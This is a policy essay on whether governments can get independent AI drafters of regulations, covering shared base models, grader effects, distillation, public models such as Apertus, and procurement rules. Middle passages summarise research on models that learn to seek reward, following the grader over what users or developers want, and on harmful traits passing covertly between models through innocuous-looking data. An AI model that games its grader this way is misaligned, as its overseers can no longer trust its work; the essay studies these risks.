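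Splitting one dataset between two models can help when the data covers a case but is misleading about it. Suppose a model trained on all the data is wrong about a case 10% of the time, and one trained on half of it is wrong 20% of the time. Two copies of the first model both fail 10% of the time, while two models trained on independent halves both fail only 4% of the time. Cohen and colleagues take a more general result from earlier work, which applies when some rule the models could learn is exactly right. With n examples in each half, the average rate of joint failure is then at most of order d/n, where d measures how complicated the available rules are. A single model's error can be of order (d/n) × log(n/d), which is larger when n is much larger than d.

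Splitting the training data can't help if the whole dataset lacks a group, because both halves lack it too. Each model is also likely to be worse on its own, and a language model trained on half the text could draft noticeably worse, so the official has to recognise which draft is right. The mathematics covers mistakes in yes-or-no decisions, not leanings in drafts of regulations, but splitting can't supply missing evidence whatever form the answer takes.

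### Sharing a base model

Many developers start from someone else's base model. Singapore's SEA-LION project has done this, for example, while Switzerland's Apertus project trained its own. Suppose that one base model in ten has a gap that makes every drafter built on it fail on a certain kind of rule, and that drafters built on the other nine never fail. If three drafters share a base, there is a 10% chance that all three fail. If each had a separately trained base, the chance would be 0.1%.

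Cohen and colleagues express this as an inequality. If q_B is the chance of failure for a drafter built on base model B, and E is the average over possible base models, then

E[q_Bᵏ] ≥ (E[q_B])ᵏ.

The left side is the chance that all k drafters fail when they share a base model, and the right side is the chance when they don't. The more base models differ in quality on a given case, the more sharing one raises the chance that all the drafters fail. Repeating only the post-training generally can't fix a gap in the base model.

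In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) propose varying the architecture too. They expect a transformer to make different mistakes from a state space model, or from a system that combines a network with formal logic. They don't count "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few of many internal components, as diverse in this way, because those components train together towards one objective. They don't measure how much a new architecture would help. A new architecture also seems more likely to change a drafter's mistakes than its preferences about, say, inspection intervals.

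### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. The method works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

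Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of a missile defence system. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and the program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

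The second program was still very useful. An average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while two programs picked at random both failed on about 13. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on fewer than one. An engineer who relied on independence would have been badly overconfident, but would still have had far fewer failures than with a single program.

Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered the method, and his colleagues objected that the experiment was small and that the students had not followed the method's development rules. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures were independent, not whether several versions were worth having. In *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997), Les Hatton argued that several versions could be more reliable than one even if their failures were correlated, because nobody knew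 how to make a single version good enough to match them.

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why writing programs separately isn't enough to make them fail independently. The programs still tend to fail together on the hardest cases, as do AI models answering the same test questions. The difficulty of a case links their failures in the same way that a shared base model would.

In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller argued that teams using different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common. One method fails on 20% of the first kind and never on the second, and the other method does the reverse. Each method fails on 10% of cases overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of cases. In this example, they never fail on the same case. This is a reason to give developers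 of AI drafters deliberately different methods rather than just keep them apart. Companies that use similar data and graders are like students who work separately but follow the same specification.

### Convergence through graders

Separate companies can also end up with models that lean the same way because their graders reward a trait that correlates with that leaning. Suppose a grader scores draft rules only for thoroughness, and half of a model's drafts are strict and half lenient. The strict drafts happen to be more thorough and average 0.6, while the lenient ones average 0.4. If training makes each kind more common in proportion to its score, the share of strict drafts rises from 50% to 60% in the first round, then to 69% and 77% in the next two, although the grader never assessed strictness. A second company with a different base model and a similar grader would see its drafts shift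 in the same direction.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait changes by

Cov(trait, reward) / average reward,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the trait and the reward rise and fall together. In a small simulated system, rewards depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that went with quality still became more common, and one that went against it became rarer. A trait that no action displayed couldn't spread at all.

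The last result means that different starting points can matter even if the reinforcement learning is identical. If one company's base model never proposes sensors instead of fixed inspections, a grader can't reinforce that option. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect, where a model's initial behaviours influence what training amplifies. Two models with different habits could move further apart under the same grader if it rewards both habits about equally.

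Varied training may make models similar in a more general way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is seeking reward, which means working out what the grader will score highly instead of just doing the task.

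A simple calculation shows why. Suppose training has 100 steps, and each step increases the weight of every strategy that works on the current task by 5%. If there is only one task, a habit that suits it and a reward-seeking strategy both grow about 130-fold, so whichever was more common stays ahead. If there are ten tasks and each habit suits only one, each habit gets ten steps and grows 1.6-fold, while reward-seeking works on every task and still grows 130-fold. Reward-seeking can then overtake the habits even if each was 80 times as common at the start. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate however rare it was at first.

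If this is right, developers with different data could all produce models that write what a reviewer will approve. Officials would then get several drafts that read well and share whatever faults reviewers tend to miss. Competition would not correct these faults, because officials would have no reason to prefer a draft without them.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported teaching versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. The later versions followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute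 the theory, but convergence on reward-seeking may depend on details of the training.

Changing the grader can also make models differ. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained a Qwen model 60 times. In every run, the model saw the same prompts in the same order and scored its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria. The resulting models included a party loyalist, one that claimed human-like feelings and one that wrote hyphenated nonsense. This was a toy project on a very small model, and most of the resulting models would make poor drafters. But it suggests that drafters trained from the same base model can behave very differently.

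A developer would have to deliberately choose the direction in which the models differ. One grader could penalise inspections that cost more than they save, and another could penalise risks that an inspection would have caught. If the graders were strong enough, the two models' drafts would tend to fall on opposite sides of what the official wants. The graders would also need to judge everything else well, because an official who wants fewer inspections still needs a model that takes corrosion into account.

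### Traits that pass through distillation

Distillation can pass one model's leanings to another. If a leading model's drafts always propose frequent inspection, a model trained on those drafts will learn to do the same. A developer can look for such examples and remove them, but some traits can pass through data that seems unrelated to them.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that one copy of a model can pass a trait to another through training data made up only of numbers. They told a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed everything else from its output. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time, and the newly trained copy did so more than 60% of the time. Harmful behaviour also passed through numbers, even after the researchers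 filtered out those with bad associations, such as 666.

They also proved a result that helps explain this. If a student network and its teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards matching the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher overall, whatever the outputs are about. A student trained on the teacher's lists of numbers also moves towards the teacher's animal preferences.

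The explanation depends on the models sharing a starting point, and the effect usually disappeared when their base models differed. Numbers generated by an OpenAI model, for instance, did not pass the preference on to a Qwen model. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which passed traits to each other and apparently started from the same weights. An agency that buys two drafters under different names would need to know whether they share a base model.

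A separate base model blocks one route for hidden traits but not all of them. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), Andrew Draganov and colleagues used ordinary-looking text instead of the numbers used in earlier work, and passed on favourable attitudes to subjects such as the United Kingdom and Ronald Reagan between different model families. Text can carry faint associations that any model could learn, whereas the numbers seem to pass traits only between closely related models.

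*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a model can also pick up traits from a judge model's scores. A developer who never trains on another company's text might therefore still pass on a trait to their own model by using that company's model as a grader. The effect wasn't uniform. In one test, the reward pushed a Qwen model towards smaller numbers, which changed how the scores related to the trait. A record of which models graded a drafter's answers could be as useful for judging its independence as a record of which models wrote its training data.

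### Prompting one model to vary

All of this takes far more work than asking one model for several different drafts. If the aim is only more varied text, prompting works well. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) collected sets of 100 product ideas for college students. They scored each set's diversity as one minus the average similarity between its ideas.

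| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one idea in each of 100 separate sessions | 0.452 |
| GPT-4o, plain request for many ideas | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o with random personas, such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.757 |
| Four models from different companies | 0.763 |
| People | 0.773 |

Personas increased variety almost as much as three extra suppliers did. The suppliers also differed little from each other. The combined set's score implies an average distance of about 0.77 between ideas from different companies' models, compared with 0.74 between ideas from the same model. An official who opens a new chat for each draft may get the least variety, because the model has no access to its earlier proposals.

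The wording of the prompt matters too. When Terwiesch and colleagues told GPT-4o to make its ideas bolder, and then bolder again, diversity fell to 0.575, as many of the products ended up with added scents. Larger sets of AI ideas covered more of what people had thought of, but even a set of 1,000 had nothing close to some human ideas. These models date from 2023 to early 2025.

*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) reports similar results for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It compares the models with people on stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. With plain prompts, every model's answers were less varied than people's on every task. Giving the models a mix of 32 personalities increased diversity in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. On a scale where 1 matches human diversity, GPT-5.4's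 slogans rose from 0.18 to 0.93.

But prompting may do little to make different companies' models differ. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The number of dimensions in which a single model's answers varied rose by 66%, while the number in which the models' average answers differed rose by 26%. On a simpler measure of distance, the differences between models didn't grow at all.

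More varied drafts can also still lean the same way. Suppose an official wants pipelines inspected every five years, and a model's drafts propose intervals from six months to two years. Giving the model personas might widen that range to between three months and four years. The four-year draft helps somewhat, but every draft is still stricter than the official wants, and a drafter that leans toward leniency would be more useful. Asking for a lenient draft helps only if the official already knows which way the first drafts lean, and even then the model chooses the accident figures and cost estimates that make each option look sensible.

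Asking a model to criticise its own draft has a similar weakness because, as Singer and Garzino Demo point out, any gap in the training data generally affects the critic too. But they count perspective as a real form of diversity, since one model might usefully analyse a problem first as an economist and then as a political theorist. Both points can be true, because a prompt can bring out knowledge the model already has but can't add what it never learned.

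A single developer would still control every draft. If a new version of its model favours stricter rules, all the personas could shift together. Without a rival, the developer would have less reason to correct the shift.

### Is building different models cheap?

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that groups of differently built models can explore more solutions, keep unpopular ideas alive and let some members take risks while others stay cautious. In their example, an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of stomach ulcers, and most researchers blamed acid. A few kept working on the bacterial explanation, and decisive evidence for it eventually followed. A second drafter could likewise preserve a policy option that the most popular model never proposes.

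Much of their case rests on research on group problem-solving, including a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that gives conditions under which a diverse group outperforms a group of the best individual problem-solvers. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution, so it supports using drafters that search in different ways but doesn't cover drafters whose goals differ from the official's. The theory of competing advisers is more relevant to those drafters, and it requires their biases to offset each other.

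They also claim that AI groups avoid the friction of human groups and replace it with "manageable, often negligible, computational costs". This is plausible for running existing models, since a second draft takes minutes. But they give no figures for building the models, and the deepest form of diversity they recommend requires training another model with different data or a different architecture.

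Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $100 million to train and $1 per draft to run, and officials need two drafts for each of a million decisions. Training one model to write both drafts costs $102 million, while training a separate model for each costs $202 million. A second draft from a different model adds only $1 million if that model already exists, but $101 million if somebody has to build it. Diversity is therefore cheap only if the agency can choose between existing rivals rather than having to pay for a new one.

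A developer with less money could start from an open base model and pay only for its own post-training and graders. It would then control the stages most likely to shape a drafter's leanings, and the model would keep most of the knowledge that competing drafters all need. The model would also keep every gap in the base model's knowledge, so for rules where a missing fact could be dangerous, an agency might still want at least one drafter built on a different base.

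## Can public and national models serve as independent drafters?

If AI companies supply every drafter an agency uses, all the drafts may favour those companies' interests. A model built by public bodies could lean differently. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that public institutions can build AI around civic principles instead of profit, and that corporate AI needs such a counterbalance. Their argument is about AI in general. For drafting, it would mean an official could compare a company's text with one that no company had shaped.

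Current AI, a global partnership that began at a Paris summit in 2025, is raising $2.5 billion over five years to build a public alternative to proprietary AI. Current AI's first product, an experimental chatbot called Alpha Chat, took seven weeks to build, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. Alpha Chat runs on Switzerland's Apertus, so Current AI didn't have to train a model for it.

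### Public models and sovereign models

A model is sovereign if a state can run and control it without foreign permission. Apertus is both public and sovereign, since Swiss public institutions built it and anyone can run it on their own computers. A public model that ran only on rented American servers would not be sovereign. A company's model could be sovereign without being public if the company built it at home and sold it for profit.

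Sovereignty matters for drafting mainly because an agency whose drafters all come from one country could lose them all at once. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) write in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and that two OpenAI models faced similar delays. If all of an agency's drafters were American, one US government decision could remove them all, even if their drafts were very different.

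An agency that downloads an open-weight model can keep using that version, but the developer may stop releasing new ones or tighten the licence. The Chinese company Moonshot, for instance, requires larger businesses that sell access to AI models to negotiate a separate agreement before offering its Kimi K3.

A public, sovereign model can still lean the same way as foreign commercial models, depending on how its developers trained it. Apertus is the best-documented case.

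### How Switzerland built Apertus

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The developers trained it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages. They removed over 2.5 million documents whose owners had opted out of AI training, and published the data and code with the model.

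The final training run took about 6 million GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), and the whole project took perhaps 10 million. Sanders and Schneier assume a commercial price of $6 to $10 an hour, which puts the cost of computing between $36 million and $100 million. That excludes the cost of staff. About 20 researchers spent most of six months on the project, and 80 other people contributed less. Switzerland already had a supercomputer with nearly 11,000 suitable chips.

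The developers wrote a charter of eleven articles to guide the model's behaviour on controversial subjects, drawing on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building. Under one article, humans must always keep the final decision. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes a survey of 163 Swiss residents. On average, 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each article. But few people would object to an AI model that prevents harm and uses verified facts. The survey is much weaker evidence of what the Swiss want when two of these principles conflict, as they usually do when a regulation is contested.

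Apertus is far behind the leading models. The first version scored 69.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while GPT-5 scored over 92%, and companies have since released stronger models than GPT-5. Sanders and Schneier compare Apertus with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT in 2022. In *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, prefers a comparison with Meta's Llama 3 models. Schlag also says that the project's purpose is not to compete with private companies' best models.

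Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026. It accepts images and audio and can reason before it answers. It can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, which is enough for a long statute and a draft amendment together. In *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), Public AI promises Apertus 2 in "months, not years".

### A Swiss model with a Chinese grader

Apertus has its own base model, though much of its training data comes from the same public web archives that other developers use. Its post-training is less independent. For controversial questions, the developers gave the charter to Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it rate Apertus's answers from 1 to 9. For ordinary questions, they used a grader built on Meta's Llama.

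Training used the ratings to compare each answer with ten reference answers to the same question, and the reward was the share of those ten that scored no higher. If Qwen rated every answer two points too generously, the rewards would stay the same, but a preference for one kind of answer can change them. Suppose five of the ten reference drafts are strict, five are lenient and all are equally good by the charter. If Qwen gives each strict draft a tenth of a point more, a strict draft earns a reward of 1 and a lenient one earns 0.5. Real ratings are noisier than this, but ranking can turn a slight preference into a large difference in reward.

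The charter limits how much Qwen's own leanings matter, because Qwen has to grade answers by principles that the Swiss team wrote. But a grader has the most influence where the principles are vague, and the charter gives no guidance on, say, how often to inspect a pipeline. The developers checked Qwen's ratings using answers that the same Qwen model had made progressively worse. That check can show whether Qwen rates worse answers lower, but not whether its ratings favour one side of a policy question.

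Version 1.5 relies on more outside models. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe taking worked examples of reasoning from Kimi, MiniMax, Google's Gemma and Qwen. To teach the model which answers to prefer, they collected answers from 24 models, had a larger Qwen model score them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and paired the best answer to each question with the worst, producing 245,898 pairs. One stage of training had no AI judge and rewarded results that a program can check, such as correct mathematics and working code. That method doesn't work for judging whether a rule strikes the right balance.

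Borrowed text can also carry traces of the model that wrote it. In one dataset, some answers still named EuroLLM, a European model, so Xu and colleagues had three other models rewrite those answers. A slight preference for strict rules would be much harder to notice than a name.

The charter's role is also smaller than the publicity suggests. Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, says that version 1.5 adheres to the charter more strongly, but only the 8-billion-parameter model went through the final stage of charter training. Xu and colleagues released the 70-billion-parameter model, which a ministry would more likely use for drafting, without that stage. The mixture of example conversations for both models had 88 questions and answers about the charter among 3.7 million text samples.

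Apertus's knowledge is probably more independent than its preferences, but independent preferences would be more useful for competitive drafting. Its leanings may still differ from Qwen's. The studies that compared how commercial models write about political issues didn't include Apertus, so they can't show whether this is true.

An agency could investigate this itself, because the Swiss team has released the scored answers and the model from each stage of training. It could have another grader, or a panel of citizens, score a sample of the same answers and count how often the preferred one changes. If that happened often on policy questions, the agency could repeat the last part of training from an earlier stage with its own graders. Customers of closed commercial models can't rescore the training answers or redo part of the training in this way.

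### Independence on a small budget

Singapore's SEA-LION project shows how a tight budget can reduce independence. AI Singapore, a government-wide initiative, has developed these models since 2023 for Southeast Asian languages and for uses such as public administration. It trained the earliest versions from scratch on a fairly small scale, but more recent ones, including version 4, are mostly adaptations of open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. Sanders and Schneier see this as a hard choice between cost and usefulness, and note that neither company discloses its training data. An official who compares drafts from SEA-LION and Alibaba's Qwen may therefore be comparing the work of related models.

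Sanders and Schneier report that an upcoming version of SEA-LION will use Apertus as its base. The change would make SEA-LION less dependent on Google and Alibaba, but Apertus, SEA-LION and Alpha Chat would all share one base model, and a gap in that model could affect all three. Sharing a base may still be the realistic option for most countries. Joshua Tan, who works on Public AI's service, told Sanders and Schneier that most lack the capacity or interest to build a large model alone.

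Private developers make the same choice. Of the 1,845 AI models that Korean developers published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% used a Chinese base and only 14.9% used a Korean one, according to Lee (2026) in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*. Qwen alone was the base for 46.8% of the models. These figures don't measure how much each model is used, but a buyer who picked two of them at random would have a better than one in five chance of getting two built on Qwen.

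### South Korea's test of independence

South Korea has gone further than most countries in defining an independent model. In June 2025 its government announced a contest to build one, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Fifteen groups applied, and five received chips, data and other support. The government planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained.

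The rules allowed teams to use open-source designs. But Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said teams had to completely clear a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) and retrain it on data they had acquired themselves, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). He compared using existing weights to "free-riding" on someone else's learning, Bizhankook reported.

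Naver Cloud, part of the company behind South Korea's main search portal, failed this test in January 2026, although it had scored enough points to advance. Its model used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models with their weights unchanged. Encoders turn images and sound into numbers the main model can process. Naver replied that they were a minor part of the system and that it had its own encoders. Kan and colleagues say that the rules on open-source components were unclear at first.

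The test is a poor guide to whether a model will draft independently, whatever its merits for sovereignty. A borrowed image encoder has little effect on how a model words a rule on pipelines. A borrowed grader could affect the wording much more, but a test of the model's weights wouldn't detect it. The first version of Apertus, for example, started from fresh weights but was trained using Qwen's ratings. A useful test for drafting would also cover who wrote the example answers and which models scored the results.

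The contest may also have made the teams' models more alike. The government spent about $45 million on data, most of which all the teams shared. This gives rival drafters similar knowledge, and any gap in that data may affect them all. In the second round, one international benchmark, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, accounted for 25 of the 100 points. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, proposed limiting its weight to 20% or 30% at most, because national budgets would otherwise go towards optimising for a foreign leaderboard. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* (서, 2026), which reported this, also quoted experts who wanted the government to keep the eliminated teams' work in use.

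One of those teams was Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people that had taken the vacant place. Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that its model scored 47 on the index, ahead of Upstage on 37, SK Telecom on 35 and LG AI Research on 31. The government eliminated Motif in August, and the other three advanced. Kan and colleagues found this baffling and criticised the vague criteria for expert reviewers and the fact that testers knew whose model they were using. The ministry replied that Motif's technology was world-class but that the model did less well on usability. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) reports that first and last place were 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 in expert review and 5 in user tests, so small differences in judgement could have decided the result.

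The more important problem for competitive drafting is that the contest is set up to reduce variety. Picking the two best models makes sense if the aim is a national champion, but an official who wants rival drafts might do better with the best model and a somewhat weaker one with opposite leanings.

By late 2026 the government was questioning its own plan. It still expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, but it will also start a separate programme in March to build a more advanced model, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The new programme has a budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), about ten times the roughly $350 million that Kan and colleagues give for the contest. It will spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 Nvidia chips and the rest on training data, and companies have to match the state's investment,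 as Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Naver also returned to state-backed AI in September, when its group won a separate project to build a sovereign cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Times (2026).

### British money for sovereign AI

Britain has concentrated on infrastructure. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a £1.1 billion plan, with £750 million for a national AI supercomputer and domestic chips. Members of Parliament had warned that the government "may not be able to count on its allies" for access to critical technologies.

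The planned supercomputer would help a British official compare drafts only if somebody used it to train or run a suitable model. In September 2026, companies including BT, PA Consulting and the AI developer Cosine asked for much more, at least £20 billion over five years. In their open letter, which Woollacott (2026) covered in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, they also asked for financial backing for British-led model development. Many of the signatories sell technology or advice to government, so they could gain from the spending they recommend.

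The sums in the letter are far larger than the computing cost of a modest public drafter. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif spent about $15 million on computing, including experiments, to train what they call the best non-Chinese open-source model in the world. The estimate excludes salaries, data and the cost of keeping the model up to date, but a government that can afford a supercomputer can probably afford a model of this kind.

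### How good does a public model have to be?

A public model doesn't have to match the best private one, since a weaker rival can still force concessions from a stronger drafter, but its draft has to be better than the fallback. Suppose, as before, that a draft's value is its quality minus its distance from the official's ideal, and that the fallback is worth 0. A public draft with a quality of 4 at a distance of 5 is worth −1, so a private drafter can ignore it. A draft of the same quality at a distance of 1 is worth 3, so the private drafter has to offer one worth at least 3. A public model that drafts quite well can therefore still be useless if its leanings are too far from the official's.

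A weaker model will also fail more often. Suppose the public model writes at the official's ideal with a quality of 4, but some of its drafts are unusable. A company has to submit its own draft, with a quality of 10, before it knows whether the public one will be usable. The company values quality and wants the rule as far from the official's ideal as it can get, so count its payoff as quality plus distance. It has two sensible choices:

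- At position 10, its draft wins only if the public draft is unusable. Winning is worth 20 to the company, and losing to the public draft is worth 4.
- At position 6, its draft always wins, which is worth 16.

If p is the chance that the public draft is usable, the company does better at position 6 when

16 > 20(1 − p) + 4p,

which means that p must be above 0.25. Just below that point, the official gains 4 on about a quarter of the rules, by adopting the public draft. Just above it, the official gains 4 on every rule, because the company makes the concession in advance. If the private model's quality rises to 20, the threshold falls to about 0.11, since losing now costs the company more. This works only if the company knows roughly how often the public model succeeds and adjusts its drafts accordingly.

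Sanders and Schneier estimate that people might prefer Apertus's answer to GPT-5's about a third of the time, based on a finding that models with 20% higher scores on knowledge tests win about 67% of comparisons. This is a rough extrapolation from chat, and nobody had yet tested Apertus in this way. Apertus's drafts would only have to be usable, even if people preferred GPT-5's, so the relevant rate could be higher than a third. It could also be much lower for complex regulations.

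The canton of Ticino already uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without a commercial provider, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), and the Basel news outlet Bajour uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. These uses suggest that the model can handle official language, though neither involves drafting. It may be good enough when officials have already settled the policy and need clear wording, a version in another language or a short amendment to an existing text. It is less likely to be good enough when a good draft depends on difficult technical analysis, such as estimating how a new inspection interval would affect the number of leaks.

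A model's ability to use long documents needs separate testing. After the first round of training on example conversations, the smaller Apertus model's score on a test of using very long texts fell from 54.8 to 8.3, and Xu and colleagues had to add another training stage to deal with this. An agency shouldn't assume that a model can use a whole statute well just because the statute fits in its context window.

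A public model could also amend the private draft instead of writing its own. Suppose a private model has written a technically excellent rule with an inspection interval of six months. The public model changes the interval to five years and adjusts the related clauses, which keeps most of the draft's quality. If the amended text has a quality of 9 instead of 10 and matches what the official wants, the private drafter can deviate from the official's ideal by at most 1 unit. The public model still has to find the clauses that matter, and some of the private model's choices may be hidden in its cost estimates. But amending takes much less skill than writing the whole rule, so it is probably the most promising role for a model like Apertus.

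Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon has defended the South Korean contest on similar grounds. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, quotes his view that industry also needs models suited to particular fields, given cost, speed and security. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects public institutions to use a more advanced model anyway once one exists. He is probably right about which draft they would adopt, but a public model can be worth keeping even if its drafts are never chosen.

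### Whose drafter would it be?

A state that owns a drafting model may use it to serve its own interests. Suppose an interior ministry funds a model, chooses its graders and has it draft a law on police access to phone data. Members of parliament then receive a draft that favours wide police powers, from a source that seems more neutral than a company. DeepSeek's model consistently supported the Chinese government in a test on international disputes, which shows that a model can side with a state, although DeepSeek is a private company.

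Competition reduces this danger, because the state's draft would be only one of several. A public model that favours the state could help parliament if the private models lean too far the other way. The worst case is when the government and the companies want the same thing. If the companies sell surveillance software, for example, the public and private drafts may all give the police wide powers, leaving parliament without a real alternative.

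National models may also serve governments more than citizens. The British letter asks for computing power for government, defence, academia and strategic industry, which is a different goal from giving the public a choice of drafts. A sovereign model that only ministries can use would strengthen their position with foreign suppliers, but it wouldn't help an opposition party or a citizens' group write an alternative draft.

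The best answer to this objection is that anyone can download Apertus, so a government's critics can use the same drafter as the government. Bajour's journalists already use it to find inconsistencies between politicians' statements and their later actions. An opposition party could ask it for a rival version of a ministry's bill, or retrain it with different graders. Publishing a national model may therefore help citizens more than public ownership alone.

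Apertus is also largely independent of Swiss political institutions, because its developers wanted to keep control of decisions about the project and avoid obligations to political bodies. Sanders and Schneier point out that this leaves it with less public oversight than people may expect of a water or electricity utility. The developers have said they intend to open the charter to a broader democratic process, but so far a small group of researchers has decided which principles the model should follow and which foreign models should grade it.

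That independence also protects the model from the interior ministry in the earlier example. If ministers could order changes to the charter, they could adjust the model before an important bill. A parliament could instead have the right to inspect the charter, graders and training data and publish what it finds, with any changes taking effect only after a long delay. This would give voters some influence over the principles and make it harder for a minister to change the model for one draft.

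## Can procurement rules keep several drafters in use?

A rival drafter, public or private, helps an official only if the official's agency has bought access to it and uses it. Procurement rules could keep officials using a rival they would otherwise drop. But most versions of a rule against depending on one vendor still leave the official with one draft.

### Four rules that sound alike

An agency could approve several vendors and let each office choose between them. It could buy from one vendor but insist on being able to switch. It could guarantee a second vendor a share of the work, or require two independent drafts for each important decision. Suppose a department writes 100 rules a year, 20 of them important, and two AI vendors, A and B, meet its standards.

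| Procurement rule | What the department could do and still comply | Rules with rival drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Several approved vendors | Every office picks A | 0 |
| Ability to switch | A drafts everything, and B could take over next year | 0 |
| 30% share for a second vendor | A drafts 70 rules and B drafts the other 30 | 0 |
| Two drafts for each important decision | A and B both draft the 20 important rules, and A drafts the rest | 20 |

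Only the two-draft rule guarantees that the chooser sees rival drafts. The other rules still have some value, because a vendor that could lose the contract has a reason to keep officials happy, and a guaranteed share gives B's staff practice with the department's work. But an official who sees only one draft is less likely to notice that it is slanted, so the department may never find out that it should switch.

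Federal agencies already have a choice of vendors. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, added Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to its main purchasing schedule. But in December 2025, when the Transportation Department showed its staff how AI could write regulations, Gemini was the only model named in the reporting.

A two-draft rule would need a definition of "important". It could use the Congressional Review Act's threshold for a major rule, which is an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. American agencies have to consider alternatives when they write their most significant regulations, but whoever drafts the regulation can also write the analysis of the alternatives. A two-draft rule would have someone else write that analysis.

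### Two products, one model

Many companies sell AI products that run on another company's model. Suppose an agency approves six drafting products from six vendors, and four of them use the same underlying model. If an official picks two products at random, there is a 40% chance (4/6 × 3/5) that both drafts come from that model. In that case, the official would have complied with a rule requiring drafts from two vendors, but might gain little from the second draft.

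Some products also choose between several models for each request, which engineers call routing. If one product sends 60% of its work to one model, another sends 50% of its work to the same model, and they choose independently, both drafts will come from that model 30% of the time. But the products may not choose independently. If both send long legal texts to the same model, both drafts of every rule could come from it, even if they use different models for most other tasks.

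The buyer therefore needs a lineage disclosure, a statement of which models a product uses and how their developers trained them. Since models can share faults through their base model, their training examples or their graders, it would have to state:

- which models, in which versions, can write or rewrite any part of a draft, and how the product chooses between them
- which base model each of them started from
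- which other models produced example answers for its training
- which models or contractors graded its answers
- when any of this changes.

A disclosure that listed only the vendor and the base model would miss, for example, that Apertus had a grader from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Vendors may consider much of this information a trade secret. But an agency that wants two independent drafters only needs to know whether the two companies used the same grader, not which one. Vendors could give the details in confidence to a testing body, which would tell the agency only what the two products have in common. The testing body could also look for undisclosed connections by comparing the products' errors. A pair that gives the same wrong answer almost every time, as a Google model and a Writer model did on one leaderboard, would deserve an explanation.

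The agency would still have to test the drafts themselves, but disclosure could rule out poor pairs before anyone pays for those tests.
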